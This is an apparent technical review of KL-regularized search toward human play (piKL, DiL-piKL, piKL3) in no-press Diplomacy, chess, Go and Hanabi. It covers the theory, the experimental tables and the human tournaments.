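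Jacob and colleagues trained a new value network to predict the results of playouts like SearchBot's, so they could search only one turn ahead, which needs much less computation.

### What the calculation converges to

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in hindsight with the best single policy, after subtracting the penalty. Jacob and colleagues prove that with a small enough step size, a player's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of iterations, whatever the other players do. The regret per iteration therefore goes to zero.

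In a two-player zero-sum game, this implies that the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game. They are also close to an equilibrium of the original game. Neither player can gain more than $\lambda \ln(1/\tau_{\min})$ by switching policies, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the anchor probability of the rarest action. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and people choose the rarest action 1% of the time, the gain is at most 0.046. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved a regret bound that holds for any step size, and showed that in these games the policies themselves converge, not only their averages.

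In their introduction, Jacob and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as convergence to an equilibrium in which each player's policy is optimal given the other players' policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor. Their proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. With seven players, vanishing regret gives the same weaker kind of equilibrium that regret matching reaches, but for the penalized game. That equilibrium describes the joint record of all players' play during the search, whereas the agent plays its own average policy separately, and seven such averages need not form an equilibrium of any kind.

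Jacob and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance from human play that holds for any number of players. In the limit, the KL divergence of the average policy from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. This bound is weak at the settings they used, so experiments are needed to measure how human the play is. Rewards in Diplomacy go up to 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 10, and a policy can diverge that far only if some candidate has an anchor probability below about 1 in 22,000.

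If the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge reaches a quantal response equilibrium, in which imperfect players choose worse actions with exponentially smaller probability. A human anchor adds information about which mistakes and habits are likely. Jacob and colleagues tested the effect of lambda in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which two players divide ten coins over three fields and try to win the most fields. As lambda rose, the policy moved toward the anchor and became easier to exploit.

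A weak penalty can leave an equilibrium that departs from the human convention. Suppose that people choose A 90% of the time in the earlier matching game, where agreeing on B scores 1.1 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose A about 98% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, there is also an equilibrium in which both almost always choose B. The penalty still helps, because an agent that adjusts step by step ends at B only if it starts by choosing A less than about 40% of the time, compared with 52% without a penalty. piKL-hedge starts near the anchor, which is well above that 40% threshold.

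### The penalty in ordinary tree search

In chess and Go the players move in turn and see everything, so a program can use Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of possible continuations one playout at a time. At each position in the tree, the version used in AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi) picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

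where $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant the designer sets. The policy $\tau$, called the prior, comes from a network. A move gets a bonus if the prior favors it, and the bonus wears off as the search tries the move more often. The final policy is each move's share of the visits.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these visit shares approximate the policy that maximizes

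$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. They prove that each new visit goes to a move whose share (counting one extra visit per move) is no higher than in the exact solution, so the shares keep catching up with it. The weight $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which means that a longer search relies less on the prior.

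Jacob and colleagues build on this result but misprint it, putting a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward distance from the prior. They also have lambda growing with $\sqrt{N}$ in the main text, but give a weight that shrinks in an appendix, as in Grill's derivation. The misprint doesn't affect the experiments, since the search uses the selection rule itself. They correctly describe a large $c$ as keeping the search near the prior and a small $c$ as letting it follow the best score.

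Compared with piKL, the order of the two policies in the KL divergence is reversed. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$ averages over the moves people make, so the penalty becomes infinite if the agent gives no probability to a move that people sometimes play. The exact solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with the constant $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the three moves in the example above, the two penalties give:

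| Lambda | piKL's penalty (common, occasional, rare) | Tree search's penalty (common, occasional, rare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675, 0.266, 0.059 | 0.674, 0.266, 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.331, 0.225, 0.444 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001, below 0.001, above 0.999 | 0.035, 0.025, 0.940 |

With a strong penalty, the two methods produce nearly identical policies. At a lambda of 0.1, the tree-search penalty gives the rare, high-scoring move twice the probability that piKL does. At 0.01, it still plays the common move 3.5% of the time, while piKL almost never does. The same lambda therefore has different effects in the two methods. Jacob and colleagues chose their direction of the KL divergence because it made the theory and the programming easier, and say that in their uses, having some reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

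Tree search of this kind doesn't work for Diplomacy, because it assumes that each player sees the previous move before choosing.

### Chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues added tree search with 50 playouts per move to the Maia networks for ratings around 1100, 1500 and 1900, without changing the networks themselves. For Go, they trained their own network to imitate human play on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. They measured how often the model's top choice was the move the person had made. In chess, they left out the first ten half-moves of each game and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

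| Model and players predicted | No search | $c = 10$ | $c = 5$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia, 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, so the best gains for the 1900 players and the Go professionals are far too large to be chance, but they are still small. For the 1900 players, the clone got 46.8% of moves wrong, and search reduced that by 1.1 points.

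The gain in strength was much larger. In 1,000 games per setting against the same network without search, search with $c = 2$ had win rates of 88.0% in chess and 87.6% in Go. At $c = 1$ the win rates were 92.2% and 94.6%, and both models still predicted people better than the clones did. All four models became less accurate than their clones only at $c = 0.5$. None of these games had a human opponent, so they don't show what rating the agents would reach among people.

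Search also improved the whole distribution of predicted moves. Jacob and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to the move a person made. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess with the strongest Maia network, and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go.

These results contradict an earlier finding by Maia's developers that tree search with a standard chess engine's settings made predictions much worse. The table suggests why, since accuracy falls when the pull toward the human network is weak. Programs trained without human games do worse still. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, matched the professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time in the versions Jacob and colleagues tested.

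### No-press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, the researchers measured prediction accuracy on 226 human games held out of training, counting how often the model's top choice for a unit matched the player's order. They measured strength in 700 games per agent, with one copy of the agent against six copies of the clone, and then one clone against six copies of the agent. An even result is 14.3%.

| Agent | Score of one agent against six clones | Score of one clone against six agents |
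|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.00001$ | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge without a penalty | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching without a penalty | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone, for both weak and strong players, and was clearly stronger. At 0.001 it predicted human orders about 6% more accurately than the searches without a penalty and also scored higher. The scores against six clones have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 6.2-point lead over plain hedge is unlikely to be chance, although 0.001 was the best of five settings. The scores also rose smoothly up to that setting and fell smoothly after it, which makes chance even less likely.

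The penalty that helped most is small. It is 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.7 percentage points of score, for always playing a set of orders that people choose once in a thousand games. A penalty of that size mostly affects the choice between moves with nearly equal estimated scores. It may help because opponents cooperate better with familiar moves, or because errors in the search's estimates make some odd moves look slightly better than they are. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

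Playing against clones also makes the agent look stronger than it is, because the clones follow the policy that the search uses as its anchor. A test with more varied opponents showed a much smaller advantage. In the mixed pool of eight agents described earlier, piKL-HedgeBot at $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the agent with regret matching. The standard errors are 0.7 points each, so the two could be equally strong. The version that matched the clone's accuracy was much weaker, averaging 15.6% in its pool, compared with 36.8% for regret matching.

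### Hanabi

A search in Hanabi has to consider the different hands that the searching player might be holding. Jacob and colleagues started from SPARTA, a search method that takes a fixed policy (the "blueprint") and looks for improvements to it one move at a time. They used a cloned policy as the blueprint. For each legal move, their version, piKL-SPARTA:

1. draws possible hands for the searching player from a network trained to guess them;
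2. plays each game to the end with both players following the clone, about 10,000 playouts per turn across all moves;
3. averages the final scores to get $Q(a)$;
4. weights the moves by $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the piKL solution.

They measured how well the agent predicted human moves in 4,000 human games, and how strong it was in 4,000 games between copies of itself. Lambda is larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run up to 25. The scores below are for agents that always take their most probable move.

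| Lambda | Human moves predicted | Score when both players search | Score when one searches and one follows the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 19.98 | 22.78 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 | 23.07 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 | 22.76 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 | 22.41 |
| 10 | slightly above the clone | 21.98 | 21.45 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

At $\lambda = 10$ the agent scored more than two points higher than the clone without losing accuracy. Its small improvement in prediction was within the margin of error. The gain was larger when the agents drew moves at random from their policies: two searchers scored 15.23, against 8.81 for the clone. Random draws sometimes produce a blunder, and under the strict rule a few blunders lose the team all its points. Those blunders have a much lower $Q$ than the alternatives, so the agent can avoid them even with a strong pull toward human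 play.

Without a penalty, a team scores 2.8 points less when both players search than when only one does. Each searcher assumes that its partner follows the clone, which is false if the partner is also searching. At $\lambda = 0.5$, two searchers do better than one. The penalty keeps both players close enough to the clone that their assumptions about each other are nearly true, so it also helps programs coordinate with each other.

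### Whether people plan or the clone was weak

Jacob and colleagues suggest that search improves predictions in chess because people plan, and stronger players plan more deeply. Several of their results fit this explanation. Search improves accuracy more for higher-rated players, and the best setting for stronger players gives more weight to search. Search helped even more when they used a Maia network to predict players rated above those it was trained on. The abstract of the 2022 conference version limits the claim to "higher prediction accuracy of strong humans".

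A weak clone could produce much of the same pattern. Good players blunder less than the network does, so search, by removing the network's blunders, would bring its choices closer to theirs even if those players found their moves by intuition. A larger network might have learned to avoid the same blunders from the game records alone. In Go, the clone was at least as accurate as any earlier imitation model for these games, but it may still have had more to learn.

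The time players had to think is harder to explain this way. For players rated around 1900, Jacob and colleagues report:

| Time per player | Clone | Clone with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 53.0% | 53.9% | 0.8 |
| 5 minutes | 53.2% | 54.5% | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | 52.9% | 54.6% | 1.7 |
| 15 minutes, plus 15 seconds per move | 53.7% | 55.9% | 2.2 |

The clone is about equally accurate for three- and ten-minute games, but the gain from search is twice as large in the ten-minute games. So people with more time more often choose the moves that looking ahead favors. Players who like longer games may also differ in other ways, and the standard error for the longest games is more than half a point. But the trend also appears among players rated around 1500, where the gain rises from 0.2 to about 0.7. This is decent evidence that people look ahead, though not that they do it the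 way tree search does.

Diplomacy fits the planning account less well. Good Diplomacy players plan, but no setting of lambda clearly predicted their orders better than the clone did. A one-turn search over 30 candidates may capture little of this planning, especially when a plan depends on what a neighbor will do two years later. The value network may also be too inaccurate to add anything the clone doesn't already reflect.

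Either explanation is adequate for an agent that only needs to predict play well in familiar positions. The difference matters when its partner faces a position with few precedents in the records, because a clone has little to copy there, while a person who plans will still look for a good move. Predicting players stronger than those in the training data would partly test this difference, but the 2021 tests all used ordinary human games.

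### Later uses of the objective

Researchers have since used the same trade-off outside board and card games. The formal analysis in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in changing environments, defines an agent's return as its reward minus a weighted KL divergence from a reference policy, taken in the same direction as in piKL. The reference policy can come from a language model or from human knowledge, and must give every available action some minimum probability so that the penalty can't become infinite. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes driving agents trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for departing from a fixed clone of human drivers. The KL divergence runs in the other direction, as in tree search, and the penalty applies to situations the agent reaches during self-play, not just those in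 the recorded drives. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues had already used piKL in self-play to train Diplodocus, replacing the single lambda with a probability distribution over several values.

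## Modeling a mix of player types in Diplomacy without messages

With a single lambda, piKL treats every player as equally attached to human habits. Real opponents may differ in how much they rely on the usual moves and how hard they look for the best ones, and an agent can't tell these types apart at the start of a game. DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), the method behind Diplodocus, represents this uncertainty by giving each player several possible lambdas.

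### Lambdas as player types

In DiL-piKL, each lambda stands for a type of player. The types range from players who mostly imitate humans (high lambda) to players who mostly seek a higher score (low lambda). The designer chooses a probability distribution over the types, which the search treats as common knowledge, but players don't know each other's types.

The search works like piKL-hedge with one extra step at the start of each iteration:

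1. Each player draws a lambda from the distribution.
2. Each player computes its policy from the average scores so far, using the piKL formula with that lambda.
3. Each player draws a set of orders from that policy.
4. The program updates the average score of every candidate, given the orders the other six players just drew.

Over hundreds of iterations, every player therefore faces opponents who sometimes follow convention and sometimes optimize. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that piKL's regret guarantee holds for each type separately, with that type's own penalty. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies converge to an equilibrium in which each type plays as well as its penalty allows against the average of the opponent's types. The guaranteed convergence is slower when lambda is smaller.

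Mixing types also changes the shape of the predictions. In the earlier example, people play a common move 70% of the time, an occasional one 25% and a rare one 5%, with expected scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Suppose half of all players have a lambda of 1 and half have a lambda of 0.01:

| Players | Common move | Occasional move | Rare move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda 1 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 |
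| Lambda 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.337 | 0.133 | 0.529 |
| Everyone at about 0.049 | 0.126 | 0.345 | 0.529 |

The last row uses the single lambda that gives the rare move the same probability as the mix does. The common move has the lowest score but is the most customary, and the mix makes it 2.7 times as likely as the single lambda does.

The gap widens if the common move gets worse. If its expected score drops from 0.10 to zero, its probability falls from 12.6% to 1.8% under the single lambda. In the mix it only falls from 33.7% to 32.6%, because players with a lambda of 1 hardly react to a difference of that size. A single lambda makes a move's odds shrink exponentially as its score falls, so the agent would be almost sure that a neighbor won't make a bad move, even one that people often make. A mix still allows for such mistakes. Bakhtin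 and colleagues describe this as a fatter tail and suggest that it makes the mix a more robust model of different playing styles and situations.

### What the agent assumes and what it plays

An agent that copied its own model of people would also copy their mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a good cooperative policy should instead be closer to a best response to the predicted play. They therefore use one set of lambdas to model the players during search and a separate lambda to choose the agent's actual orders.

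The matching game shows what the extreme settings do. Suppose again that people choose A 90% of the time, and that agreeing on A scores 1 and agreeing on B scores 1.1:

| Lambda attributed to the players | Agent's own lambda | Resulting agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Clone | 0.82 |
| Very high | 0 | Best response to a clone | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | Equilibrium that ignores human habits | 0.90 if it settles on A, 0.11 if it settles on B |

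When all players share one lambda, as in piKL, changing it moves the agent between the first and last rows. Using one setting to model the players and another for the agent's own play also lets the designer move the agent toward the second row. Diplodocus models the players with a mix of high and low lambdas and uses a low one itself, which puts it between a best response to a clone and an equilibrium.

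During the search, the agent samples a lambda for its own seat from the same mix as for the other seats, because the other players don't know its type. It switches to its low lambda only when it chooses its real orders. If the search let the other players respond to the low-lambda policy, it would model them as able to foresee the agent's unusual moves.

### Self-play with a fixed anchor

RL-DiL-piKL uses this search inside self-play, in the training loop that *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* introduced for DORA. Unlike DORA, Diplodocus starts from networks trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the anchor policy on about 46,000 games from webdiplomacy.net, some with messages and some without. They used only the play of people in the top half of the ratings and skipped turns on which a player had run out of time, so the anchor models fairly good players. The anchor stays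 fixed during self-play, while the proposal and value networks start out trained on human games and keep learning.

As in DORA, a search looks one turn ahead over up to 50 candidate sets of orders per player, and both networks learn to predict its results. But the search uses 256 iterations of DiL-piKL instead of regret matching. Because this produces a separate policy for each lambda, the program draws a lambda at random to decide which policy the players follow and which one the proposal network learns.

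For a position $s$, the value network learns through the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the search gives to the combined orders $a$ of all seven players, $f(s,a)$ is the position they lead to, $r$ is any score paid out on that turn, $\gamma$ is a discount on later scores and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In DORA, $\sigma$ came from a search without any penalty, so the value network learned what positions are worth to copies of DORA. Here it learns what they are worth when some players follow human habits and others play well.

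Drawing lambdas at random teaches the proposal network to suggest both ordinary human moves and stronger ones that people seldom find, and it trains the value network on positions from both kinds of play. The developers dropped DORA's double-oracle search for overlooked moves because the human anchor and the mix of types already produced enough variety.

They trained two versions of Diplodocus, each with two player types. One way to get a sense of the lambdas is to calculate the penalty for always playing a set of orders that people choose once in a thousand games:

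| Agent | Training lambdas | Penalty, in percentage points of score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 and 0.1 | 0.07 and 69 |
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 and 0.1 | 6.9 and 69 |

Both versions train with players whose lambda is 0.1, who do little more than imitate humans. Their other partners are very different, since a player with a lambda of 0.0001 will depart from human play for a tiny gain.

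BRBot's training fits the same scheme, with a lambda of 0 for one player and a practically infinite one for the other six. (A table in the appendix lists these two values the other way around, which contradicts the description and is probably a slip.)

In real games, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High use the same settings, so they differ only in what their networks learned. Every turn, each agent samples up to 30 likely sets of orders per player from its proposal network. It then runs DiL-piKL with four equally likely lambdas (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and chooses its own orders with a lambda of 0.0001. On the first turn, the four lambdas instead range from 0.01 to about 0.32, and the agent plays at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

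### Scores against other programs

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the agents in a population of programs. They added one agent at a time to a pool of eight baseline agents, filled all seven seats at random from the pool, and kept the games in which the tested agent had at least one seat. Each agent's average comes from 1,000 games, with a standard error of about one point:

| Agent | Average score |
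|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU, retrained | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| DNVI (self-play from a clone, without a penalty) | 15% |
| HedgeBot (search with cloned networks, without a penalty) | 14% |
| DORA, retrained | 13% |
| Self-play agent of Anthony and colleagues | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |

The first seven share one network design, so their scores are comparable. The last two used their developers' older networks, which probably explains some of their deficit.

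The lead over BRBot and HumanDNVI-NPU is far too large to be chance, but the pool favors Diplodocus, which trained with players much like the baselines. Every baseline relies on human data, and five of the eight use DiL-piKL, four with cloned networks and one with networks from self-play. The test shows that Diplodocus does well among human-like programs, which may not behave like people.

Adding DiL-piKL to networks trained only by imitation gave little or no improvement over hedge without a penalty, but adding it to networks trained with RL-DiL-piKL raised scores a lot. The benefit therefore depends on self-play with the penalty. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from using several lambdas. Bakhtin and colleagues write that sampling lambda works better in practice than fixing it, but they do not report scores for an agent trained by self-play with a single lambda.

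### Drift from human moves during training

If the anchor works, an agent should get stronger while staying close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked both during training. They measured strength by playing each agent against six copies of HedgeBot. They measured closeness to human play by counting how often the agent's proposal network gave the highest probability to the move a person had made, in about 630 games held out from training.

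DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued, and both ended far behind Diplodocus-High in score and in predicting human moves. DNVI is the more informative case because it drifted even though, like Diplodocus, it began as a clone of human play. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably and still predicted human moves well, which is strong evidence that a permanent penalty for departing from human play limits drift better than a human starting point alone.

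The accuracy figures, though, describe the proposal network, which learns to predict both of its training types, and both types in Diplodocus-High are penalized substantially for unusual moves. In a real game the agent chooses its orders with a lambda of only 0.0001, so its play is probably less typical than the curve indicates.

### The tournament with people

For the 200-game tournament against people, the researchers recruited 62 participants, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net. Each game had one agent and six people. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. All players were anonymous, and the participants knew that one player was a program but not which one. The researchers paid participants by the hour rather than by result to reduce the temptation to collude.

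To keep games to a few hours, players had five minutes per turn, and each game could end at random. The chance was 20% at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% from 1913 on. The participants knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

Besides average scores, Bakhtin and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to a tenfold higher expected score. The ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and for the power each player was assigned. The second adjustment matters, because the fitted ratings put France 102 points ahead of England, which means that the same player would expect about 1.8 times the score with France. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games:

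| Elo rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% | 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

Among players with more than two games, the two Diplodocus agents had the highest averages. Two people did better over fewer games, one with 35% in two games and the other with 29% in one game.

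DORA clearly did worse than the other agents. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over BRBot is only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. For a 4-point lead to be twice its standard error, each agent would need to play about 400 games instead of 50. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly separate it from BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group, which seems right. Most of the evidence for preferring it to a best response against a clone comes from the games between programs.

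In roughly the first 80 games, the contractor who ran the tournament also ended play too early, so too many games finished between 1909 and 1911. This could have favored players who gain centers quickly, but everyone at a table was subject to the same error, and the researchers corrected it as soon as they found it.

### What expert players saw

Anonymity kept people from ganging up on the agent, but it also prevented players from learning each other's styles and deciding whom to trust, as they ordinarily do in Diplomacy. To make up for this, Bakhtin and colleagues arranged the blind reviews in which three experts criticized BRBot's cooperation. Each expert reviewed seven games per agent, one for each power, and no two experts saw the same game.

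| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like agent | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent on every question but otherwise disagreed sharply. The first considered Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and the third rated it very strong. The second called it very weak because it often abandoned its own position for questionable ventures elsewhere. The first expert ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High in strength. With only seven games per agent, some of the disagreement probably comes from which games each expert got.

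They also disagreed about cooperation. The first expert thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into working with others and would have liked it least as a partner. The third thought it signaled well and matched its supports to human moves, but kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined and often tried to side with whoever was attacking it. The first expert said Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid good signaling before it could have an effect. This is expected from a search that looks one turn ahead and starts over each time.

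A later account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked on CICERO and played against Diplodocus, supports part of the second expert's complaint but takes a kinder view of the results. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories of surprising behavior by AI systems, he recalls that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mostly with fleets. This left its border with France weak, but most French players didn't attack because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, gave up its entire homeland, which meant it could build no new units. It later recaptured its homeland and finished in a very strong position.

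Zijlstra also describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Italy moved into one of his home centers early, normally an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units in place, which had no tactical use and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Italy immediately attacked.

The agent may not have planned this apparent trick. It picks orders afresh each turn, so it may have offered support because people often do so in that position, and attacked later because the player had left an opening. Either way, the player lost by trusting a signal that people understand, so human-like signals don't make an agent a reliable ally.

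Zijlstra says he now heads for safer regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, instead of defending his home centers first. He still avoids the full German opening because it stakes the whole game on one alliance, although he suspects it would raise his average. Dharna and colleagues attribute this difference to the agent maximizing its average score, while people also try to avoid very bad results. The low lambda used in play, 0.0001, fits this explanation because the penalty hardly discourages an unusual plan that promises a slightly higher score.

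Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus and CICERO as playing Diplomacy at superhuman levels. The tournament doesn't support such a strong claim for Diplodocus. Zijlstra's examples are games he remembers years later, so they illustrate the agent's style but not how often its gambles succeeded.

### A language model trained on piKL's choices

RL-DiL-piKL needs a great many self-play games. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to get a strong no-press agent with fewer games by starting from a general language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They had DipNet play games and ran piKL-hedge on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor and the same penalty weight of 0.1 for every player. They then converted the positions and orders into text and trained the language model on them, giving more weight to orders with higher values in the search.

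The model writes orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already written. To make this work, the value of an order for a single unit has to reflect all the ways of completing the set. Xu and colleagues define it as

$$Q^d = \ln \sum_{\text{completions}} \exp\{Q + \beta \ln \tau\}$$

where $Q$ is the value of the complete set of orders, $\tau$ is its probability under the anchor policy and $\beta$ plays the part of lambda. They prove that if each unit's order follows these values, the complete set has the same probability as it would if the model chose all the orders together. In practice, they replace the sum with a lower bound based on the orders the search sampled.

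The agent had to write its orders one at a time to play well. Against six copies of DipNet, the full agent scored 29.4%, while a trained version that wrote all its orders in one step scored 0.8%. The same language model without the extra training scored 9.9%.

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM beats CICERO with 1.5% of the training data. In the main comparison, one agent played no-press games against six copies of another, and none searched during play. DipLLM's average score was 23.0% and that of CICERO's policy network was 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.3 points or less. In a separate test against six copies of CICERO that did search, DipLLM still scored above an equal share of one-seventh.

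The 1.5% is an estimate, because CICERO's developers did not publish how much game data they used and Xu and colleagues inferred it from the number of processors. The figure also leaves out the text Llama had already been trained on. CICERO was built to negotiate, but these games had no messages. Diplodocus, the more natural opponent, was not tested.

No people took part either. DipLLM learned from a search anchored to a human clone, but its opponents were all programs.

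## Playing Hanabi with people

In Diplomacy, an agent that misreads its neighbors can still do well by taking their supply centers. Hanabi has no opponents, so every misunderstanding hurts the whole team. Hu and colleagues presented piKL3, their Hanabi agent, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. They tested it with 56 strangers of mixed ability, and then in repeated games with experts.

piKL3 uses piKL's penalty in three places. A method called piKL-IL (IL for imitation learning) turns the human clone into a set of stronger partners. A second method, piKL-BR, trains a best response to those partners. During play, a search checks the best response's moves. The settings differ at each step:

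| | piKL-IL | piKL-BR | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | Clone | Clone | piKL-BR |
| Policy used for playouts | Clone for both players | No playouts | piKL-BR for the agent, piKL-IL for its partner |
| Games used to learn to guess hidden cards | Clone with itself | None needed | piKL-BR with piKL-IL |
| Lambda | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 0.1 | 2 |

### Guessing the hidden cards

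piKL3 starts from the BoardGameArena clone described earlier, which averages 19.72 with a copy of itself. Each time Hu and colleagues drew a game for its training, they shuffled the colors at random. The rules treat all five colors alike, so each game can stand for 120 equally valid ones. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an earlier clone of 208,974 games from the same site, but that clone only stood in for people in tests. In piKL3, the clone shapes the agent itself.

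To search, the agent needs to know which hands it might be holding. The original SPARTA search lists every possible hand and crosses out those for which the partner's policy would have chosen a different move. If the policy is always to point out a playable 1, and the partner discards instead, the agent can cross out every hand that contains a playable 1. This fails with people because they eventually make a move that the model would not make for any hand the agent could be holding, which leaves no hands on the list.

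Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the list with a neural network. It takes the history of the game from one player's point of view and predicts that player's cards from the oldest to the newest, taking the cards it has already predicted into account. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_j \ln p(c_j \mid h, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

where $h$ is the history and $c_j$ is the $j$-th card. Simulated games supply the examples, because the simulator knows every card. During a search, the agent draws hands from this network, rejects any that contradict the hints or the visible cards, and plays out the game from each of the others. In games between programs, the method kept 55% to 91% of the benefit of exact search while using between 4.6 and 35.8 times less computation. With people, the main advantage is that the network still produces a usable guess after an unexpected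 move.

These guesses depend on the partner. A hint about a single red card suggests a red 1 only if the partner uses hints that way, so Hu and colleagues train a new belief network when they change the policy they assume for the partner.

### Partners of different strength

piKL-IL produces its partners in four steps:

1. It trains a belief network on games that the clone plays with itself.
2. For each new game, it draws a lambda for each player separately. It picks 1, 2, 5 or 10 with equal probability and adds random variation, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the number picked.
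3. Both players search on every turn. They spread 10,000 playouts evenly over the legal moves and weight the clone's probabilities by the resulting scores, as in piKL-SPARTA.
4. After 250,000 games, it trains a new network to imitate these players. An extra input tells the network which of the four numbers a player's lambda came from.

The new network could then be used for the playouts in another round, with the original clone still as the anchor to prevent drift, but one round was enough. A player in a two-player game has at most 20 legal moves, so each move got at least 500 playouts. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 GPUs.

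Suppose people choose one move 100 times as often as another. A searching player finds the two equally attractive only if the rarer move's expected score is $\lambda \ln 100$ points higher. That is 4.6 points at a lambda of 1 and 9.2 at a lambda of 2. At a lambda of 10 it is 46 points, which is more than the maximum score, so the player never reverses a preference that strong. Search still makes blunders rarer at that lambda, because a 15-point difference in expected score changes the odds between two moves by a factor of 4.5.

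Hu and colleagues played 5,000 games at each setting, with standard errors of 0.05 points or less:

| Lambda given to piKL-IL | Score with itself | Score with piKL-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
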